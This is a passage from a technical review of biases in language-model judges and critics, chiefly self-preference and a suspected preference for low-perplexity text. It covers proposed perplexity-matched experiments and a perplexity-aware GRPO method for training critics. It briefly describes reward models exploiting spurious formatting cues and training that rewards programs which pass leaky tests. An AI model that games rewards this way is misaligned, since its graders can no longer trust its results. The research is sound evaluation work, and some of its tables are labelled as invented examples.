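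A surplus can arise without any preference for authorship or style, because a judge that works on the problem again will probably reach the same wrong answer and so favour its own solution over one with a different wrong answer. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only stand-ins with the same wrong answer as the judge's. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the surplus was then 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, and negative for the other eight judges. These three strong judges therefore seem to favour something in their own solutions besides the final answer.

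### Why the swap doesn't rule out low-perplexity bias

The swap changes who wrote the wrong answer, but it doesn't control for how predictable that answer is to the judge. Another model's wrong answer may be just as predictable, since models use similar textbook phrasing and often make the same mistakes. A judge that always voted for the more predictable text would then treat both wrong answers alike, so its surplus would be zero even though it based every vote on perplexity.

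The small surpluses are therefore evidence against the idea that most judges recognise and favour their own work, but they leave low-perplexity bias untested.

In Wataoka and colleagues' study of chat answers, models assigned lower perplexity to their own text than to other models' text. If that also holds on MATH500, a judge with a low-perplexity bias should vote for its own wrong answers more often than for the stand-ins from other models, but seven of the 11 judges did the opposite. Either the bias is weak in those judges, or the stand-ins were about as predictable as the judges' own answers. Without perplexity measurements, we can't tell which.

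Roytburg and colleagues also left out stand-ins from the judge's own model family, and the results barely changed. A bias toward low-perplexity text should have made the surplus grow, because text from other families should be less predictable to the judge. However, the result is weak evidence against such a bias if only a few of the stand-ins came from the judge's own family.

In the OPS results described earlier, Qwen2 accepted its own wrong solutions more than twice as often as Mistral's, although both sets gave the same wrong answers to the same problems. Being unable to solve a problem can explain why a judge is easy to mislead, but when it accepts one wrong solution and rejects another with the same answer, the difference must come from the solutions themselves.

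### A control matched on perplexity

Awuni and colleagues call for an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed. Pombal and colleagues and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) have compared judges' preferences at equal perplexity, in work on scoring rubrics and on answers in different languages, but nobody seems to have combined such matching with the swap. It could work like this:

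1. Take a wrong answer by the judge (A). Collect many solutions by other models that reach the same wrong answer to the same problem.
2. Compute the judge's perplexity on each of them.
3. Choose one whose perplexity is nearly the same as A's (B), and another by the same author whose perplexity is clearly higher (C).
4. Have the judge compare A, B and C, one at a time, with the same correct answer, in both orders.

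The difference between the votes for A and B measures the effect of authorship at equal perplexity. The difference between B and C measures the effect of perplexity with authorship held fixed. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | A compared with B | B compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't solve the problem | Equal votes | Equal votes |
| The judge recognises and favours its own work | More votes for A | Equal votes |
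| The judge has a low-perplexity bias | Equal votes | More votes for B |

Suppose the judge votes for A 60% of the time, for B 58% and for C 40%. Authorship then accounts for 2 points and perplexity for 18. The ordinary swap would mislead with either stand-in. With B, the surplus would be 2 points and the judge would look unbiased. With C, it would be 20 points and the judge would seem to prefer its own work. The actual surplus of 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B could therefore come from authorship, perplexity or both.

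The main difficulty would be making B and C differ only in perplexity. The error in C might be easier to spot, so people who don't know the perplexities should rate how obvious each error is. Solutions should also have similar lengths, because a single improbable step raises the average more in a short text. Computing perplexity under an unrelated model would help too. If the votes follow that model's perplexity just as closely, the judge is probably reacting to a general feature of the text rather than to what is familiar to that judge. Repeating the experiment with correct solutions would show whether the judge also rejects unfamiliar ones too often.

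The p-value for Qwen2.5-72B implies that its surplus varied from case to case with a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 160 cases instead of 20 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Strong models don't make enough mistakes on MATH500 to supply that many, so the problems would have to be harder.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

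If judges go wrong because they haven't solved the problem, reasoning before the verdict should help. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that it did, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed evidence. The table compares their results for five judges on MATH500, with the harmful rate taken from Chen's study and the surplus from Roytburg's.

| Judge | Harmful rate, no reasoning | Harmful rate, with reasoning | Surplus, no reasoning | Surplus, with reasoning |
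|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | −4.7 | −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | −3.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | +9.4 | +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | −2.8 | +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | +12.4 | +8.3 |

The harmful rate fell for all five judges. It was lower still, between 15% and 35%, for versions of the Llama and Qwen models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. But those models judged their own answers, so they faced a different set of errors.

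The surplus rose for three of the five judges. This is consistent with the first result, because a judge can get better at rejecting wrong answers overall while improving less on its own. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B voted for its own wrong answers 49.7% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40.3%. With reasoning, the figures fell to 46.6% and 27.7%. Reasoning helped less with its own mistakes, probably because it often repeated them when it worked through the problem again.

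Outside mathematics, the surplus was lower with reasoning for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five on MBPP+. All these comparisons are rough, because the two conditions used different numbers of cases (for example, 28 without reasoning and 122 with it for Qwen2.5 14B on MATH500).

Reasoning doesn't seem to remove the link with perplexity either. The judges in Lu and colleagues' study all reasoned before giving a verdict, and those that found a model's text more predictable still accepted more of its wrong solutions. The study didn't test judges without reasoning, so the link may be stronger in that case, as we would expect if judges rely on perplexity only when they haven't worked out the problem.

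*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning protects judges against several other biases. It used three small Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a "thinking" phase, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 77% to 96%. It improved overall accuracy by 10.5 points and used about 1.8 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead improved accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation.

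The researchers then added irrelevant cues and measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Thinking raised this consistency from 83% to 91% when they swapped the order of the answers, from 87% to 92% when they told the judge that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 74% to 83% when they padded the worse answer.

Padding is the closest of these cues to fluent wrong reasoning, and it remained the most harmful even with thinking. Part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy, since a judge that is guessing changes its answer easily. Even with thinking, the smallest model did slightly worse than chance on difficult chat comparisons and safety questions. The study didn't test self-preference or perplexity.

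### Evidence from stronger judges

One recent result supports the view that poor grading can look like self-preference. In Chae and colleagues' experiment with ready-made sentences, two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave everything nearly the same score. Self-preference was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale in the main analysis, which included all ten judges, and fell to 0.003 when those two were excluded.

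Strong judges can still favour their own answers when quality is roughly equal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on chat answers, using pairs to which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given almost the same average score. It measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer when other models had written both. Like the swap, this baseline shows how the judge behaves when its own work isn't involved.

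Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference (31 points), followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 (23 points). Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models most strongly (−23 points), choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs compared with a baseline of 42%. A low-perplexity bias should push every judge towards its own answers, so either the bias was weak in the nine that favoured others or something else outweighed it.

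Reasoning models also had both positive and negative self-preference scores. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B favoured itself slightly more than the ordinary version did (12 points versus 9), while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored about −10. The two negative scores are hard to interpret because, judging by their baselines, these models chose the same answer in both orders in only about a fifth of pairs.

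Yang and colleagues also had the most biased judges pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority choice as the verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average, so breaking the judgement into explicit steps seems to help, though most of the bias remained.

Measures of self-preference that ignore answer quality can be badly misleading. Awuni and colleagues found that the obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family's answers than other families', correlated at 0.95 with the quality of those answers, so they held the answers fixed and compared judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did the same with medical answers and found that judges still ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this self-preference by about 8%. If self-preference depended mainly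 on recognising authorship, naming the author should have increased it. Holding the answer fixed rules out differences in general quality, but not the possibility that a judge finds its own answer more predictable than other judges do.

Strong judges also make mistakes that a lack of knowledge can't easily explain. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5, in its high-effort thinking mode, grade 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs came from GPT-OSS, another OpenAI model. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five of its verdicts fixed this. With only two problems, the 15% error rate is weak evidence about proofs in general. But a judge with a correct solution no longer has to solve the problem, so being unable to solve it can't be the only reason for these errors.

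## Preferences that remain when perplexity is held fixed

If perplexity fully explained a judge's preference, the preference should disappear among texts that are equally predictable to the judge. Any preference that remains has another cause or comes from measuring perplexity badly. Two 2026 studies made this comparison, one with answers in different languages and one with judges that grade their own work. Neither study used worked math solutions.

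### An English answer against a Chinese one

*Fairness or Fluency?* examines language bias, the tendency to prefer answers in certain languages regardless of content. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, received multiple-choice questions, each with the correct answer in one language and a wrong answer in another. One of the two answers was always in English, and the prompt told the judge to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer.

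An obvious explanation is that models have read far more English than, say, Yoruba, so English answers are more predictable to them. Testing this takes some care. A judge that usually starts with "The answer is" will find a bare answer surprising whatever it says. The researchers therefore computed perplexity in three steps:

1. They asked the judge the question without the options, to see how it would normally phrase an answer.
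2. GPT-4.1 put each option into that phrasing, so that the two versions differed only in the core of the answer.
3. They computed the judge's perplexity over the tokens of that core alone.

Preference here is the log-probability of choosing one option minus that of choosing the other. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between this preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, including when the correct answer was in Chinese and the wrong one in English. Perplexity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

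The Chinese answer is always correct in that setting, so the correlation can't come from correct answers being more predictable on average. But it could still arise because a judge that can answer a question will assign the correct option low perplexity and also choose it. The three-step procedure makes this explanation more likely because it removes differences in phrasing and leaves the content. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that judges favor fluent wording.

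The researchers concluded that perplexity can't fully explain language bias. For a given perplexity difference, M-Prometheus-14B chose an English option more often when the other option was Chinese than when both were English. Adding language to a regression that predicted preferences from perplexity alone improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

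Language probably does affect judges' preferences when perplexity is held fixed, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers could not check GPT-4.1's rephrasings by hand, and they acknowledge that noise in the perplexities would make language look more important than it is. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages. Models often split words in less common languages into more tokens, and the later pieces of a word can be easy to guess, so two answers with the same perplexity per token can differ greatly in total probability.

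### Self-preference among the most predictable answers

Pombal and colleagues gave each judge one answer and one requirement at a time and asked whether the answer met the requirement. Programs could check the requirements in IFEval (instructions such as "use no commas") and LiveCodeBench (tests that code must pass). For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the reference verdict was the majority vote of five models.

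They measure self-preference with the ratio introduced earlier, dividing a judge's FPR on its own answers by its average FPR on unrelated models' answers. The FPR here is the share of failed requirements that the judge marks as met. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Qwen3 4B, for example, wrongly passed 28.8% of the tests that its own programs failed and an average of 13.0% for unrelated models' programs, which gives a ratio of 2.2.

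The perplexity analysis covered the nine judges with open weights. For each judge, the researchers sorted the answers of all 12 models in the study into quartiles by that judge's perplexity, then recomputed the ratio within each quartile. The table gives the ratios for three of the four quartiles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Lowest perplexity | Third quartile | Highest perplexity |
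|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 3.00 (0 to 7.05) | 1.51 (0 to 5.49) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 0.23 (0 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0 to 0.40) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 17.63 (0 to 44.17) | 0.00 |

The ratios in the upper perplexity quartiles are unreliable because those quartiles contain very few of the judge's own answers, which usually have low perplexity for it. Suppose a quartile contains only four of the judge's own wrong answers, and its FPR on other models' answers is 5%. The ratio is 0 if the judge passes none of the four, 5 if it passes one, and 10 if it passes two.

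In the lowest quartile, self-preference clearly remained on LiveCodeBench. On HealthBench it was so small that a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would pass 20.6% of its own. On IFEval it was absent. Without the split by perplexity, all nine judges had IFEval ratios slightly above 1 (1.03 to 1.30), although most did not differ significantly from 1. The IFEval result is therefore what one would expect if perplexity explained self-preference.

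Quartiles are also a coarse way to hold perplexity fixed. Each judge wrote one twelfth of the answers. If nearly all of these fall in the lowest quartile, they make up about a third of it and may be concentrated at its lower end. The judge's own answers could then still have lower perplexity than the ones they are compared with, which could explain some of the 1.48.

Errors can also differ in how easy they are to spot, even when perplexity is equal. Pombal and colleagues addressed this separately by grouping programs by how accurately all 12 judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group, so the difficulty of its errors doesn't seem to explain its self-preference. But GPT-5 was not in the perplexity analysis, and no result holds both difficulty and perplexity fixed.

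The researchers also asked the nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). Pombal and colleagues conclude that self-preference is more closely associated with recognition than with perplexity.

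However, as in Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, perplexity could explain both recognition and preference. The figures also pool nine judges. If the judges that most often label programs as their own also favour their own programs most, the pooled ratio will be higher for recognised programs even if recognition has no effect. Splitting the programs by both recognition and perplexity, separately for each judge, would help to distinguish these two explanations from an effect of recognition itself.

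### Part of the cause or all of it

Wataoka and colleagues concluded from chat answers that self-preference may arise only because a judge's own text is familiar to it. The LiveCodeBench result contradicts that as a general rule, but perplexity could still be one of several causes.

Suppose a hypothetical judge wrongly accepts 30% of its own wrong answers and 20% of other models'. When the answers are equally predictable, it accepts 24% and 20%. Perplexity then accounts for 6 of the 10 points of self-preference, and something else accounts for the other 4. Similarly, Awuni and colleagues found that adjusting for likelihood shrank the family effect but did not remove it.

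The tasks also differ. Wataoka and colleagues' judges chose between two chat answers, where wording can reasonably decide which is better. To check a program against a test, a judge has to work out what the program does, and it can repeat its own mistakes however predictable the code is. This would also explain why self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench but not on IFEval, where looking for commas takes no such reasoning.

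Wataoka and colleagues found similar win rates for a judge's own answers and other models' answers at equal perplexity, but they could have missed a difference as small as the one on HealthBench.

### Changing the wording but not the content

Existing answers sorted by perplexity can also differ in any other way, so rewriting the same answer comes closer to testing cause and effect.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, by Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng, used multiple-choice questions about long passages of prose. Each judge compared its own answer and short justification with another model's. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge was wrong and the other model was right.

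Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced self-preference, but the effect was modest. Mistral Small picked the correct answer in 26.8% of these pairs before the change and 33.5% after it. Three other judges improved by about 3 points each. The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse, because human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. The edits also affected judges' choices more when the edited answer was their own than when they judged other models' answers.

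That difference fits the low-perplexity explanation, because small edits change a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. Some detectors of machine-written text rely on this effect.

But Mahbub and Feng tested a different edit, in which each judge paraphrased the other model's correct answer. If low perplexity were the main cause of self-preference, this should have made that answer more attractive by making it more predictable to the judge. Instead, judges favoured their own wrong answers more than before. The researchers attribute this to judges picking the answer they agree with once the styles match. The result is some of the best evidence that perplexity is not the main cause, but it is not conclusive, because they did not measure perplexity and the paraphrases may have lost details that made the correct answers convincing.

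Wording still mattered when the justifications were swapped, so that the judge's own model wrote the one for the correct option and the other model wrote the one for the wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while weaker judges became less likely to. But justifications differ in content as well as style, so the stronger judges may have favored their own arguments for their quality, not just their familiarity.

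Results for code were mixed. After another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's wrong programs without changing their output, the judge preferred GPT-4o's correct programs in 50% of pairs, up from 39%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figure stayed at 37%.

Self-preference also shrank but did not disappear when Chen and colleagues tested answers rewritten in one style. They checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning by plotting numerical representations of the texts, a method that could easily miss a changed fact.

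Other studies measured accuracy instead of self-preference. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score answers, by having Llama 3 70B paraphrase the question and both answers. One standard reward model ranked 86.6% of reasoning pairs correctly before the paraphrasing, which lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points.

Changing the answer format reduced accuracy more. In the original mathematics data, the final answer appeared in a box in every correct solution and under an "Answer" heading in every wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The reward models had probably learned to associate the box with correctness, and they could rely on this spurious cue without being sensitive to perplexity.

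Rewording doesn't always affect how well judges find errors. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the step where a record of multi-step work went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 found the error in 174 of the original records and 178 of the rewritten ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 and 168. The confidence intervals rule out changes of more than about 5 points. This suggests that small changes of wording have little effect on these judges, but paraphrasing a single step may barely change the perplexity of a long record.

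Paraphrasing can also raise or lower perplexity. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), language models rewrote personal stories that had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, a small older model. The average fell to 17.7 when GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, but only to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mao and colleagues raised the perplexity of students' mathematics when they rewrote it in a standard format. An experiment that uses rewriting to study low-perplexity bias therefore has to measure perplexity before and after.

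### A rewriting test for mathematics

Research on retrievers, the models that rank documents by relevance to a search, offers a method that could be used to study judges. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 7B rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, which raises perplexity. Average relevance scores fell as perplexity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.8 on all three document collections, although averaging removes most of the variation between documents.

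Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores. It predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, then predicts relevance from that perplexity. Of 18 estimates, ten were significantly negative and none significantly positive. The method assumes that a model's rewriting affects relevance scores only through perplexity. This is doubtful because rewriting may also make a document clearer. Comparing rewrites generated at different temperatures partly avoids this problem, since a model has then rewritten every version.

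A similar test for mathematics could work like this:

1. Take solutions in which experts have marked the first error, such as those in ProcessBench, along with an equal number of fully correct ones.
2. Have several models rewrite the sentences at different temperatures, leaving the equations, the order of the steps and the final answer alone.
3. Compute the judge's perplexity on each rewrite. For each solution, keep one version with low perplexity, one with high perplexity and one close to the original, all of similar length.
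4. Check that correctness has not changed. A program can compare the equations and answers. Experts who don't know the perplexities should confirm that the reasoning is equivalent and that any error is at the same step and equally visible. If one version fails, drop all three.
5. Have the judge grade every version separately, then compare the FPR on wrong solutions and the FNR on correct ones.

It would also help to include some rewrites that change correctness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses "label flips", which keep an answer's topic and structure but make it clearly wrong, to check that a judge changes its verdict when it should. A judge that doesn't is too insensitive to errors for its other results on the test to mean much.

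The results might look like this for 400 wrong and 400 correct solutions. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | BI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | 160 (40%) | 48 (12%) | 28 | 74% |
| Close to the original | 140 (35%) | 64 (16%) | 19 | 74.5% |
| High perplexity | 120 (30%) | 80 (20%) | 10 | 75% |

Going from high to low perplexity raises the FPR by 10 points and lowers the FNR by 8, so the BI rises by 18. Accuracy changes by only one point because the changes in the two error rates almost cancel.

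The test compares two versions of each solution, so it needs fewer solutions than a comparison of unrelated ones. Suppose that, of 400 wrong solutions, the judge accepts 65 only in the low-perplexity version and 25 only in the high-perplexity version. Its acceptance rate is then 10 points higher for the low-perplexity versions, with a standard error of about 2.3 points.

Comparing the two error rates also helps distinguish bias from confusion. If the high-perplexity versions had an FPR of 48% and an FNR of 20%, both rates would be 8 points higher than in the low-perplexity versions, and the BI would still be 28. The judge would be worse at grading unfamiliar wording but no stricter, much like the strong judges that marked real students' answers in Mao and colleagues' study.

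The test could also show how much of an existing preference perplexity explains. Suppose the low- and high-perplexity versions differ by 0.30 in average log-perplexity, and this difference changes the FPR by 10 percentage points. In the OPS benchmark, Qwen2 accepted 39 percentage points more of its own wrong solutions than of Mistral's. If those two sets of solutions also differed by 0.30 in average log-perplexity, perplexity would account for about 10 of the 39 points, and the rest would need another explanation.

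Different ways of raising perplexity may have different effects. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, random variable names almost certainly made programs less predictable, yet they made judges more lenient. Some rewrites should therefore use rare synonyms and others unusual word order, and the results should be reported separately. The same design would work for a process reward model, with step scores in place of verdicts.

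The three open models in Tian and colleagues' study are the natural first choice of judges because they already show the slope that the test is meant to explain. Adding larger and newer open models would show whether the effect is limited to small models from 2024.

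## Training a critic against the low-perplexity bias

A critic that passes fluent errors and rejects clumsy correct work needs retraining, but training can also create this bias or make it worse. This can happen when a biased judge supplies the labels for a new critic, or when a critic that learns by trial and error rarely tries the verdicts that would correct it. Tian and colleagues designed their training method to solve the second problem.

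### When a biased judge supplies the labels

Suppose a developer had Qwen2 label the solutions in OPS, the benchmark in which three models reach the same answers to the same problems, and then trained a new critic on those labels. We can calculate how many labels would be wrong from the error counts given earlier, though this is not an experimental result.

| Author of the solutions | Labelled correct | Of these, actually wrong | Labelled wrong | Of these, actually correct |
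|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 523 | 228 (44%) | 107 | 20 (19%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 424 | 163 (38%) | 206 | 54 (26%) |
| Mistral | 323 | 105 (33%) | 307 | 97 (32%) |

Half of each model's solutions are correct, but 83% of Qwen2's solutions would be labelled correct and only 51% of Mistral's. A critic trained on these labels could match many of them just by recognising how Qwen2 writes. If perplexity causes Qwen2's leniency towards its own solutions, the new critic would inherit the low-perplexity bias.

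In ordinary data, where fewer solutions are wrong, the "correct" labels would be more reliable and the "wrong" labels less so. If 80% of the solutions were correct and Qwen2's error rates stayed the same, 16% of the Qwen2 solutions it accepted would be wrong, compared with 11% of the Mistral solutions it accepted. Among the solutions it rejected, 48% of Qwen2's and 65% of Mistral's would be correct.

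Label errors of this kind do more harm than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) explains why this is true for models that learn to program by passing tests. Random errors in the reward largely average out, and the paper cites evidence that training can tolerate an error rate of up to 15%. But a weak test that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time, so training keeps rewarding the model for writing it. A labeller that consistently passes fluent errors would probably have the same effect on a critic.

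Tian and colleagues avoided most of this problem by taking the verdict labels from an answer key. Their training set has 5,760 solutions to MATH training problems, in equal numbers from the three models, and half of each model's solutions are wrong. The critic also has to name the first wrong step. For those labels, they used the 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) they had used to filter OPS, and counted the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error.

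They dropped any solution whose step scores conflicted with its overall correctness. The critic was therefore never trained on wrong solutions in which the PRM had rated every step as sound. Some of these may have been the fluent errors that would have been most useful for training it.

Checking against human labels is safer. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model write step-by-step verifications of solutions, and kept only the verifications that matched human labels at every step. A thousand of these were enough to train their models.

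Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, needed more than 20,000 labelled proofs, too many to check by hand. They collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of these proofs, defined by the problem source, the model that wrote the proofs and how it generated them. Twelve groups failed, so unanimous agreement between models was not enough to ensure reliable labels. In the other 18, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time on average.

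### How GRPO trains a critic

The second problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the critic learns from the rewards for its own verdicts. Tian and colleagues started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. Older methods such as PPO train an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several outputs for the same prompt, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. For a critic, it works like this:

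1. The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, each ending in a verdict. Tian and colleagues used five.
2. A fixed rule gives each critique a reward.
3. The advantage of each critique is its reward minus the average reward for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of critiques with a positive advantage more probable and those of critiques with a negative advantage less probable. One limit caps how much a single update can change the probabilities, and a penalty keeps the critic close to its original version.

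Written as a formula, the advantage of critique i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₅)) / std(r₁, …, r₅)

The critic receives a reward of 0.8 for accepting a solution labelled correct. For rejecting one labelled wrong, it receives 0.6 plus a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the step it names matches the labelled first error. A mistaken verdict adds nothing, and following the required format always adds 0.1.

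Tian and colleagues chose this graded scheme because they found that a right-or-wrong reward made the critic answer "correct" too often. The full reward is easier to get on a correct solution, which has no error to find.

Suppose four of five critiques accept a wrong solution, while the fifth rejects it and half-matches the labelled error. The four each get a reward of 0.1, and the fifth gets 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2. The average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the advantages are −0.5 for each acceptance and +2 for the rejection.

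If all five critiques accept the wrong solution, they all earn 0.1 and every advantage is zero, so the critic learns nothing from its mistake. The stronger the critic's bias, the more often this happens. A critic that rejects a fluent wrong solution 30% of the time will produce at least one rejection among five critiques in 83% of cases. If it rejects such solutions only 5% of the time, that falls to 23%.

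### Weighting verdicts by perplexity

Tian and colleagues' version, perplexity-aware GRPO, multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on the perplexity of the solution. It first splits each training batch by the true label, into critiques of correct solutions and critiques of wrong ones. It then splits each half by the critic's verdict, which makes four groups. The weights are

- solution accepted: w = perplexity / average perplexity in the group
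- solution rejected: w = average perplexity in the group / perplexity

For solutions with perplexities of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and a group average of 2.0, the weights come out as follows.

| Perplexity | Weight if the critic accepts | Weight if the critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The method gives the largest weights to verdicts that go against the low-perplexity bias by rejecting predictable solutions or accepting surprising ones. The method's strength depends on how widely the perplexities vary. With perplexities of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, the weights for accepted solutions would range only from 0.93 to 1.07.

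The formula doesn't depend on whether the verdict was right, so the weights don't necessarily push the critic to reject fluent text. The next table is for a solution with a perplexity of 1.5 that the critic rejects once in five attempts, again with an assumed average of 2.0 in every group.

| True label | Verdict | Plain advantage | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rejected (once) | +2 | 1.33 | +2.67 |
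| Wrong | Accepted (four times) | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| Correct | Rejected (once) | −2 | 1.33 | −2.67 |
| Correct | Accepted (four times) | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.375 |

The weights increase the critic's bonus for correctly rejecting a fluent error and equally increase its penalty for rejecting fluent work that is correct. They also reduce the penalty for accepting a fluent error, which is the mistake the bias causes. The critic therefore learns more from verdicts that go against its preference, whether they are right or wrong. It will reject fluent text more often only if those rejections are right often enough.

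This weighting avoids teaching the critic a new bias against fluent writing. But the weights only affect verdicts that the critic samples. When all five critiques accept a fluent error, their advantages are zero with or without the weights. Exploration can increase only indirectly, as the first successful rejections make later ones more likely.

Tian and colleagues' second change is to average the loss (the quantity that training minimises) separately for correct and wrong solutions, leaving out critiques with zero loss, and then take the mean of the two averages. Plain GRPO averages the loss over the whole batch.

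Averaging by class matters even though the training set is balanced, because solutions whose critiques all earn the same reward drop out, which can leave a batch unbalanced. If a batch had 240 usable critiques of wrong solutions and 80 of correct ones, plain averaging would give the wrong solutions three times as much influence, while averaging by class would give both groups equal influence.

### What the training achieved

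Tian and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, plain GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the critic learned to imitate GPT-4o's step-by-step critiques. Dr. GRPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its adjustment for the length of each critique. The table gives accuracy on OPS, followed in brackets by the average absolute value of the balance indicator (BI) over the three authors' solutions. Lower values of this average are better.

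| Training | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.71% (34.39) | 64.07% (21.70) | 52.38% (84.65) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.00% (17.78) | 71.48% (17.67) | 68.31% (13.65) |
| Plain GRPO | 74.76% (35.24) | 75.56% (36.61) | 68.41% (32.70) |
| Dr. GRPO | 77.14% (29.63) | 76.72% (31.96) | 66.88% (40.64) |
| Perplexity-aware GRPO | 79.79% (17.14) | 77.94% (16.83) | 68.83% (24.66) |

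The new method was the most accurate for all three models. Its lead over the next best method was 2.65 percentage points for Qwen2, 1.22 for Llama 3.1 and 0.42 for Mistral. On 1,890 solutions, that is about 50, 23 and 8 more correct verdicts. The lead for Mistral is too small to count as evidence of an improvement.

The results follow a similar pattern on ProcessBench, where the critic has to find the first error that human experts marked. Each score combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that gives every solution the same verdict scores zero. The table shows averages over ProcessBench's four sets of problems.

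| Training | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.55 | 15.28 | 13.70 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.64 | 27.71 | 21.19 |
| Plain GRPO | 37.95 | 38.91 | 27.09 |
| Dr. GRPO | 40.24 | 40.43 | 28.08 |
| Perplexity-aware GRPO | 42.24 | 42.56 | 28.45 |

ProcessBench is the more demanding test because its solutions come from many models, while the solutions in OPS come from the same three models as those in the training set. The method's advantage over Dr. GRPO was about 2 points for Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, and again very small for Mistral.

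All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Tian and colleagues saved a copy of each critic every 50 steps during 400 steps of reinforcement learning, then reported the copy with the best average on OPS and ProcessBench, the same two benchmarks used for the final comparison. Picking the best of eight copies this way favors those that scored well by chance. They selected the baselines in the same way, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but a lead of one or two points could come from this selection. Choosing the copy on a separate set of problems and training each method several times would have shown how much of the lead is real.

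### Did it remove the low-perplexity bias?

The untrained Qwen2 was far too lenient with its own solutions, but plain GRPO overcorrected and made it too strict. Its BI went from +66.03 to −22.86 on its own solutions and from +2.54 to −51.75 on Mistral's. The average size of its BI hardly changed, at 34.39 before training and 35.24 after.

The counts for Qwen2 on all 1,890 solutions show what perplexity-aware GRPO then added.

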